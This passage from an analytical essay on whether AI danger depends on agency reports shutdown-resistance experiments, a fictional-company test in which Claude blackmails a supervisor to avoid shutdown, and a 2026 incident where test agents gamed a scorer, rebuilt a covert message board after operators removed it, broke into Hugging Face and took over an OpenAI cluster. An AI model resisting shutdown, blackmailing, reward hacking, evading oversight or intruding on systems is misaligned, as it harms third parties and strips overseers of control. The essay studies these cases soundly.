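Without any instruction to allow a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Thorstad, who discusses the experiment in detail, gives these rates for different wordings:

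| What the instructions said about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4: 88–95% |
| Allow it | GPT-5: 0%; o3: 2%; Grok 4: 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4: 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4: 2% |

A plain request stopped GPT-5 from resisting and almost stopped o3. Grok 4 still resisted in about two-thirds of trials when the instruction covered unfinished tasks, and it nearly stopped only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

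The position of the instruction also mattered. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message. In the worst case, the resistance rate reached 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The effect of position is a problem for operators because developers usually put their standing rules in the system prompt, and a rule about shutdown would naturally go there too.

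A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs training in AI safety, repeated the system-prompt version with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original experiment. This reproduced the basic finding, and with so few runs the difference in rates could be due to chance.

### Clearer instructions

This resistance has at least four possible explanations. The model may be pursuing the task, which it can't finish if it is shut down. Training may have given it a drive to keep running for its own sake. It may have received two conflicting instructions and given priority to the wrong one. Or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story in which a machine outwits the people trying to switch it off.

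These explanations make different predictions. A model with a drive to keep running should resist shutdown even after it has finished its task, and more strongly if someone is about to delete it. A confused model should comply once its instructions make clear which instruction takes priority.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these predictions in a similar environment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times:

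| Version | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Anything except an immediate request for the next problem counted as a failure, including looking around the file system or trying to save answers. The 93 per cent of runs that failed in the first version therefore include much milder behaviour than the 88 to 95 per cent that Schlatter and colleagues counted as resistance.

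The clearer instructions also told the model which action counted as complying. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. If an event never happens in 500 independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent, and for 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3 per cent. The BlueDot participant tried similar wording on o4-mini and saw no resistance in 100 runs.

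These results count against a strong drive to keep running. Gemini accepted deletion, and it accepted shutdown without any special wording once its work was done. Its written reasoning suggests that the task was why it resisted shutdown in other cases. Whenever it was told to allow shutdown and failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the problems or at least avoid losing its progress.

The reasoning also gives some support to the idea that the model was treating the test as a story or a puzzle. In 89 per cent of those failures, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model that treats a shutdown as part of a puzzle may behave quite differently in a real one.

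Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour, and that the experiment is too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for survival if there is one. They see the result more as a sign of accident risk, where nobody intends the harm, than as a sign of a model pursuing its own agenda. They don't claim their wording would work in other settings, and they didn't test Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to persuade.

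### A means or an end

One commenter on the DeepMind post thought it had answered the wrong question, because the worry was about survival as a means, not an end. On this view, the models saw that staying on would help with the task, but obeyed the clearer instruction because they gave instructions more weight. Developers can forbid this behaviour in the prompt, but they can't list every other harmful action that might help with a task.

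One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the narrow form and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the experiment. The commenter answered that the narrow form was what had worried people all along, because a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to many more situations.

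The commenter is right about the theory, since a model that values running only as a means to finish its work has no reason to resist shutdown once the work is done. But the researcher is right that this narrow form of resistance is much easier to manage, because an operator can end it by withdrawing the task or saying which instructions take priority.

The experiment can't show how much weight the models give to the operator's instruction. A few maths problems matter very little, so even a slight reluctance to disobey could outweigh them. A better test would keep the clear instruction and make the unfinished task matter more.

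Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He gives four reasons not to conclude from this that AI systems will cause catastrophes. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths experiment. It was a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that continued despite an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. Clearer instructions stopped the resistance in the models DeepMind tested.

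His third reason is the weakest, because o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of trials with an instruction in its system prompt. His first reason could support either conclusion. A model might take more care when it can see that continuing would hurt people, but a handful of sums was enough to produce resistance. Thorstad is still right that nobody should estimate a future system's behaviour in a catastrophe from a shell script and some arithmetic. He draws the modest practical lesson that shutdown requests should be clear and include the reason for them.

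### Blackmail in a fictional company

Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested models in invented workplaces. In the best-known case, which Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Blackmail is a clear example of an output that makes sense only because of its effect, since the threat works by changing what the supervisor decides. It also comes earlier in the chain of events than the interference in the maths experiment, because Claude acted on the person who would give the order rather than the machinery that would carry it out.

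The explanation is harder to settle. Imitation of stories is more plausible here than in the maths experiment, because the emails resemble a predictable thriller plot, with a secret, a deadline and a person with power over the main character. Bengio observes that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in the text that models learn to imitate, and he thinks this may reinforce the instrumental reasons for staying in operation.

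A single scene can't separate these influences. Researchers could change the scene so that the supervisor's secret was useless as a threat but there were other ways to prevent the shutdown. A model that was only completing the obvious plot should do little, while one choosing actions for their effect on the shutdown should look for another method. Researchers could also have the supervisor explain the shutdown and tell the model directly to accept it, as DeepMind did with the maths problems.

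Even if imitation fully explains the behaviour, it could still do harm, because a real supervisor who received the threat would be in the same position whether the model was pursuing a goal or continuing a story. The explanation does help predict when the behaviour will occur. An imitator should behave badly mainly in situations that resemble stories, so developers could reassure themselves by testing it in ordinary ones.

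### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an unscripted incident occurred while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and had no internet access or permission to contact one another.

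OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 10 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. On 20 July OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, and it disclosed this the next day.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never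 intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

### What the agents were after

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness that the agent was supposed to use couldn't lead to the flag. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

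The agents could have submitted the flags they had found and passed. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The agents spent the following days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include. OpenAI notes that the effort did not raise their scores.

METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, with these results:

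| Reason in the agent's reasoning (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records from earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

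METR had no time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and calls it a primary driver of the incident, though it agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to harm Hugging Face. Most seem to have had only a vague idea of how breaking in would help.

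A fixed habit can't easily explain this, because the agents changed their plans in response to something they had read about the scorer. The late version of o3 similarly changed its behaviour based on what it had learned about its grader. The agents were choosing actions for their effect on a score, but they misunderstood how it was produced.

### The obstacles they met

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to the closed-route test. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service since May, and by 4 July their traffic had crashed it. OpenAI's security team fixed the weakness they knew about, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had set up a new message board by a different method and had regained internet access.

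The agents persisted, but it isn't clear whom they were resisting. The people who rebuilt the service didn't yet understand the importance of the message board, so nobody told the agents to stop using it. To an agent, the repair might have looked like any other fault. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents behind the new board had been trained while the old one existed. They may already have had a habit of looking for such channels, even though they had to find a new way to make one.

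The limits on the task itself were much harder to misread. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents would fail if they used anything else. In the transcripts it checked for this, METR found that agents often acknowledged their behaviour was unintended, and it found none that had decided the attack was part of the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

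Agents went further on harder tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more computation to spend on reasoning were also more likely to join. Gui's coding models showed the same pattern on a small scale, searching for leaked answers mostly after getting stuck.

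Some agents did stop. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it as social engineering. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to do so.

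When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, a few of the remaining agents decided to wait or told the board that the route no longer worked. Others turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The group as a whole could persist even when some agents gave up on one route, because another agent could take up a different one.

### Agents that ended their own runs

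How the agents treated their own runs is some of the best evidence on whether they had a drive to keep running. To learn about the scorer, the group needed agents to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks or stop running. Recruiters looked for volunteers, preferably agents that had nearly used up their allotted computation, and some agreed.

One volunteer still had a very large budget but believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, because it had already seen its flag. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay for two hours but appears to have gone ahead after a third agent pressed it to keep its promise. A different agent cancelled its experiment when it calculated that the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit to the others.

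A strong drive to keep running would have produced more refusals. The reasoning fits a system that values a run for what it can still achieve. It also fits Bostrom's point about software that can copy itself, since similar agents would keep working toward the same result. But it gives operators no guarantee, because agents that give up a run to help other agents cheat might protect the run if that helped more.

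The incident didn't directly test whether the agents would resist being shut down. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside their control probably ended their runs without warning, so they would have had no chance to resist.

### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It traces several to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

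OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It now plans to reward models for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. According to its technical report, persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

When the company also repeated ExploitGym tests with the software and system prompt that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports DeepMind's finding that context and instructions have a very large effect. The reduction is less reassuring when many agents are running. If it had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have been left, and it took only one to start the board.

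METR's conclusions are narrower, because its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration during a limited period. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but says that it might not have detected them.

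Of the four explanations for the shutdown experiments, pursuit of the task comes closest to fitting this incident too, if "the task" means getting a pass. Ambiguous instructions explain less here than in the maths experiment, because the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. But they showed some confusion about who could authorise an action. One agent stopped because it thought an action would do unauthorised harm. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. A researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which may be why they took orders from one another so readily.

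Imitation may explain the style of the episode. The agents wrote about a "swarm" and a "collective", and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games. But stories contain both machines that cling to life and heroes who sacrifice themselves, so imitation would be consistent with anything the agents did about their own survival. It also doesn't explain how they found new weaknesses in real software, where each step has to work and looking plausible isn't enough.

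### Two other incidents

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes two more cases from the same year. In one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It invented several identities to persuade one of the project's human maintainers to approve the code. After someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

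In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. They made some edits under the name of one of the wiki's administrators, and investigators haven't established why.

The agent in the British tests adapted when people who knew that something was wrong resisted it. That makes it a better example of persistence against opponents than the Hugging Face attack, where most of the obstacles were automatic. The maintainers had authority over their project but not over the agent, so its behaviour does not show how it would have responded to the institute's own staff.

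### Whose failure it was

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects to describing such events as the recklessness of an agent. Bengio had called the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call about agents that cheat and deceive. In a reply to his post, quoted in The Indian Express, Dignum argues that an artefact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests its developers chose. If it deceives people or tries to preserve itself, she says, this is evidence about the developer's safety case, testing and release decisions, "not about an emergent will by the software".

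Dignum's practical concern is that people who say a model "wants" or "chooses" something tend to look for the remedy in technical research, and to treat incidents as an unavoidable part of building a new kind of intelligence. People who look at the institution instead ask for mandatory testing before release, duties to report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm. She accuses companies of turning a business decision into a technical inevitability when they present incidents as unfortunate side effects.

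Much in OpenAI's own account supports her. The company gave agents impossible tasks and left its monitoring of their reasoning switched off for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

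Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, interprets the incident in much the same way. She says that the agents developed no malicious intentions but operated within an inadequate system for scoring and detecting what they did. In her view, attributing human motives to AI shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny and even wins OpenAI some admiration.

In September, Bengio wrote that his choice of words is "not intended to absolve AI developers of accountability". He attributes the behaviour to the path that companies have chosen for developing AI, and says that better governance and a different way of training could correct it. He and Dignum therefore agree about who is responsible, but they differ over how well one can understand the developer's choices without describing what the trained system tends to do.

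The claim that agency is the source of danger doesn't assume that a will appeared in the software from nowhere, so Dignum's argument against that idea doesn't refute it. A policy can get all its tendencies from its developers' choices and still pursue an outcome that none of them intended, as the policy trained to collect a coin did when it ran to the end of the level instead.

Her case for liability may need a description of those tendencies, because it depends on what a developer could have foreseen. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, it closed one route and restarted the tests. That would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software fault, but it was a poor response to agents that look for another route when one closes. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have known better is relying on the fact that the agents behave this way.

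### Selection and persistence in each case

All of these cases show selection, since the systems took actions that made sense only because of what they would lead to. They differ more in what the systems persisted against:

| Case | Outcome the behaviour served | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Finishing the task | Against the operator's shutdown, though it almost disappeared when the instructions put shutdown first |
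| Fictional company | Preventing the shutdown | Against the operator's plan, in an invented scene that invites imitation |
| Hugging Face | A passing score | Against impossible tasks, another company's defences and the operator's restrictions; no test of a direct order to stop |
| British security tests | Getting the code accepted | Against people who challenged the agent but had no authority over it |
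| German-language wiki | Solving tasks together | Not established |

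## Dangers that do not need an agentic AI

If OpenAI had removed its agents' tendency to choose actions for their results but kept everything they knew about breaking into servers, the agents wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face in July. The system could still have told anyone who asked how to break into a server. Comparing an AI with and without agency, while holding its abilities fixed, gives an idea of how much of the danger depends on agency. Soares and MIRI would say nobody can separate the two in practice, but the thought experiment is useful even if they are right.

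*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* lists four kinds of existential risk from AI: malicious use, structural pressures such as arms races, accidents, and AI systems whose goals conflict with their operators'. Only the last clearly disappears if the AI is not an agent. Any danger that remains may still depend on the agency of something else, such as a user, a scaffold, a company or a market.

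### A question about paperclips

In 2022 a writer called Veedrac published *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story about a language model whose developer has avoided almost every trait that worries safety researchers. The model has no wants, no memory between runs, and doesn't know where it is or whom it works for. Each run amounts to about ten seconds of human thought.

A developer asks a model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program. The program prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs the code.

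The model could have written this without a hidden motive. It had learned that language models can turn simple ideas into working programs, and a helpful expert might well have suggested using a language model. But the program is a crude agent, with a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it.

In one of the story's two endings, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it. In the other, the developer runs it and it happens to work. Some of the model's runs detect that the effort is badly coordinated and write further programs to track the time left and record results in a database. The programs spread to other machines, and the best-organised group shuts down the rest. The model is no smarter than before, but the programs around it keep prompting it for improvements, and the outcome is deadly.

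Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning very strong selection for good answers, and that agents are only the means by which it does harm. A model is trained to give good answers to ordinary questions, and for some questions a very good answer is to build an agent. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one. If the developer has humans run a paperclip factory with the model only advising them, the model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong instructions.

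In the ending where the program runs, agency has moved from the model to the scaffold, which selects for paperclips and carries on when individual attempts fail. Someone who thinks agency is the source of danger can accept this. Veedrac accepts much of it too, calling the story an allegory about agents arising from systems that aren't agents. Veedrac also concedes that the model's answer contained "some core shards of consequentialism", because the model had considered what the program would lead to.

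The harmless ending also supports the view that agency is the source of danger. A model that wanted its program to run might have tried to persuade the developer to run it, but this one gave its answer and stopped. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* acknowledges that this makes such a model look much safer than an agent.

The story does undermine the idea that a system is safe because its developers checked the model for goals and found none, since a few lines of code can supply them. The factory version poses a different danger. It contains no loop and no artificial agent, but people would know how to build the machine.

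### Separating the search from the agent

A commenter argued that agency and the power to optimise can be separated only at a very abstract level. People have to think while they carry out a plan as well as while they make it, so the commenter found it misleading to imagine adding agency to a finished plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story works one step at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is different from being the agent that takes it. The commenter admitted to not having read the post carefully but stood by the objection, and said the post read more like a story than an argument.

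Veedrac's distinction is similar to Christiano's between a model that suggests actions and a scaffold that carries them out. It works for the separate parts but may fail for the whole system. Suppose a program asks a model every minute what would do most to increase the supply of paperclips, then does whatever the model suggests. One day the model's input includes a note that the owner is about to stop the program. Taken literally, a good answer to the usual question is to copy the program to another machine. The combined system would then resist being stopped, even though neither the model nor the program would do so alone. The owner could probably prevent this by adding to the question that the program must allow itself to be stopped, much as clearer instructions ended Gemini's resistance in DeepMind's tests.

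Another commenter doubted that highly optimised results are usually dangerous. The most precise possible measurement of a piece of wood is a harmless number on paper, although the equipment needed to obtain it might not be harmless. Veedrac answered that the number is safe because it comes from a very limited range of possible results, and that a baseball sufficiently optimised for speed would end the world. This answer is reasonable, but if strong selection is harmless when its results can't reach far into the world, then optimality isn't dangerous by itself either.

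### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen describes a danger that would remain even if no AI ever acted by itself. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. One real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and tried to bring about the apocalypse it had predicted. It killed dozens of people in several attacks with chemical and biological weapons. According to the historian Charles Townshend, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Most such groups have been less competent, and Nielsen worries that AI would give them the skills they lack.

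Nielsen's general argument rests on Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis, which says there may be some cheap, easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, anything that speeds up science brings its discovery closer, even if every AI involved only answers questions. Nielsen agrees with sceptics that this is a worry about scientific ingenuity in general. AI matters because it could quickly find a recipe that might otherwise have taken centuries to discover, and because it would let people with much less expertise use that recipe.

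The number of people with access makes a large difference. Suppose that each person who could use a recipe for ruin has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. These numbers are invented:

| People able to use it | Chance that someone does within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

Developers can train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Armed forces and some open-source groups will also want systems with fewer restrictions.

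Nielsen thinks AI could escape human control, but he doesn't consider this the fundamental issue, because the same destructive power would be dangerous in human hands. He objects when people summarise his view as a worry about misuse rather than rogue AI. He also argues that research on controlling AI has made matters worse, because reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell, which helped to start a race to build more powerful systems.

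A cult member who uses a non-agentic AI to cause mass death supplies the agency that the AI lacks. They look for ways to kill many people, try again after a failure and hide from the police. The danger still involves agency, but it is human agency that existed before the AI, and developers can't remove it through training.

A defender of the claim can reply that a human opponent is easier to deal with than a superintelligent one. Murderers need equipment and time, their accomplices may talk, and the police can arrest them. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical response to his scenario is a version of this argument, in which societies could control the equipment for making viruses and use AI to improve their defences, as they have adapted to earlier technologies. He answers that this works only if AI's abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that some weapons are much easier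 to build than to defend against.

Neither power nor agency is clearly more fundamental than the other. A recipe for ruin kills no one unless somebody uses it, and an agent with no power is harmless. Nielsen's argument is strongest as a warning about priorities. If developers removed agency from every AI system and sold the systems to everyone, they would still have to decide what the systems should explain.

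### Losing influence to systems that obey

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people to keep them running. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for defence has a reason to keep both reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, even if elections continue. Losses of economic and political power can reinforce each other, because people with less economic power have less say in politics, and political decisions affect who has economic power.

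People often hand over decisions safely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they usually keep some way to change the rules or take back their authority. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose every realistic way to restore their influence, which could happen while they are still numerous and prosperous.

The early stages of this process might look like ordinary office work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want, even though every team includes a person.

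*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight paths to permanent disempowerment that would remain even if researchers had solved the shutdown problem, including for very powerful AI. In some, an AI resists shutdown after all, for example because competing developers build systems too powerful for the solution to work on. Others don't require the AI to resist. Hospitals and power grids might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster, or a company that switched off its AI might lose its business to one that didn't.

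GideonF compares this last case to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each earn 3 if both switched off their AI managers, and 1 if neither did. If only one switches its AI off, it earns nothing and its competitor earns 5. Each company earns more by leaving its AI on, whatever the other does, so both leave their AIs on and earn 1, even though their off switches work perfectly.

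Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If human labour lost its value, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax it. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They would also face the dilemma repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

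Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always bring real power. The British tax authority still collects money in His Majesty's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. An AI working for a government might similarly serve the institution rather than the person at its head. Another commenter questioned the comparison because British kings didn't lose their power peacefully, and Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament.

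In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this last objection. He complains that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might slow things down, such as people organising against a technology. He still sees cause for concern, because he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of very advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

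GideonF assumes only that the AIs don't resist shutdown, so the AI managers in these scenarios may still pursue results for their owners. The thought experiment has to exclude that too, leaving systems that only answer questions. This would slow the process considerably, because companies would still need people to carry out decisions, and those people could refuse. But it might not stop the process, because ministers might approve everything an AI recommends if rival countries do the same, which would leave them with little more influence than if they had no vote.

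Organisations that use a non-agentic AI may themselves be agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reports the philosopher Christian List's view that a group can be an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. A large company arguably meets these conditions. A market has no obvious goal, but it can still be persistent in the behavioural sense. If one company switches off its AI, its customers go elsewhere and automation continues by another route.

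A defender could therefore say that agency is still the source of the danger and that the agent in this case is the market, but this defence would concede much of the original claim.

If a market counts as an agent, so does almost any social trend that continues despite opposition. The claim that the danger in powerful AI comes from agency is then of little use to developers deciding which AI systems to avoid building.

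### Mistakes in important places

An AI can also do harm just by being wrong. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as making every other kind of risk worse. They cite the AI Incident Database, which records over 1,000 cases where AI caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions. Most such harms are local. A mistake can be catastrophic only if the system controls something that can cause a catastrophe.

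People have already given machines that kind of control. Nielsen mentions trading algorithms, which contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He also mentions Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch nuclear weapons automatically if the country's leaders were dead. He uses these examples to answer people who doubt that humans would give machines much power, but they also suggest that a disastrous accident would need little agency.

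A government could connect its missiles directly to a classifier that only reports whether a nuclear attack has begun. If the classifier raised a false alarm on one day in 100,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 years would be about 10 per cent. The classifier has no preference about what happens next, so removing agency could not reduce this danger. Making the classifier more accurate would help, as would requiring a person to confirm any launch.

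The officials who connected the classifier to the missiles do have agency. They wanted their country to be able to retaliate even if an attack killed them, so they prepared a second way to do it. But neither they nor the classifier selected for a war that started by mistake. The system existed because of the officials' goals, but the missiles launched because the classifier made an error. The Flash Crash is less clear-cut because trading algorithms do select for profit, though none needed to select for a crash.

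Defenders of the view that agency is the source of danger can reply that engineers can usually fix a fault once they have found it, because a mistake does not resist correction. This is a good reason to worry less about accidents that people survive and can learn from. It does not help if the first accident is a nuclear war, and it helps less if thousands of organisations rely on copies of one model with the same fault. If Hägele and colleagues are right that future failures will mostly resemble industrial accidents, these cases deserve more attention than they usually get in the debate about agency.

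### How much of the claim is left

Misuse could cause a catastrophe without an agentic AI if a recipe for ruin is possible, and an accident could do so if somebody gives an unreliable system control of nuclear weapons. Neither seems far-fetched, and either possibility is enough to refute the broad claim that every AI catastrophe requires an agentic AI. Veedrac's paperclip program refutes the claim only if "the AI" means the model without the software around it.

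Bengio and colleagues make the narrower claim that humans won't lose control of an AI that lacks agency. Misuse doesn't contradict this claim, because a cult member who misuses an AI still controls it. Gradual disempowerment is a more serious challenge, since people could lose control of their society even if every AI system obeyed its owner. But this scenario is less convincing if the systems can only give advice, and Davidson's objections weaken it further. It gives Bengio's supporters reason to define control precisely, but it doesn't yet refute them.

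All of these cases involve harm without a very capable agent pursuing a wrong goal, so they don't count against the claim that such an agent would be dangerous. But Nielsen's argument suggests that giving every AI the goal its owner intended wouldn't be enough to keep people safe.

These cases also don't settle whether agency is the largest contributor to the danger. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes agentic AI as the clearest route to an existential catastrophe, and possibly the hardest to avoid. The many recorded accidents don't contradict this, because frequent small harms are weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

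The causes also overlap, as Grey and Segerie emphasise, so their shares of the danger needn't add up to 100 per cent. Suppose there are 100 equally likely routes to catastrophe. Fifty need only an agentic AI, 30 need both an agentic AI and a malicious user, and 20 need only a malicious user with a system that answers questions. Removing agency would block 80 of these routes, and removing malicious users would block 50. Agency would be the largest contributor in this invented case, but a fifth of the danger would remain without it.

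## Whether capable systems can be built without agency

Removing agency from AI would leave some dangers in place, but it would be worth doing if the resulting systems were useful enough. Researchers proposed ways to do it long before today's language models existed. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is now working on the most detailed proposal so far.

### Tools, oracles and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute that later became MIRI for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a much more capable system could work the same way, recommending actions without taking them.

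An oracle, a similar design, only answers questions. Much of the early work on oracles was about how to confine a superintelligence, on the assumption that one already existed. But confinement doesn't remove any goals the system has, and an oracle could pursue them through its answers, because people act on those answers.

In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler called his collection of narrow services Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, each with a limited task and limited resources. Some services would help develop others, so the collection could become extremely capable without any part having a long-term goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems might collude.

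Karnofsky and the oracle researchers described how people should use a safe system, but they said less about how to train one that has no goals. Scientist AI is mainly an attempt to solve this training problem.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes three components of agency. Scientist AI would keep intelligence, greatly restrict affordances and eliminate goal-directedness. It could know as much as any other AI, but it could only output probabilities, and its training would not lead it to prefer one outcome to another. The restriction on affordances is a backup safeguard.

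The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

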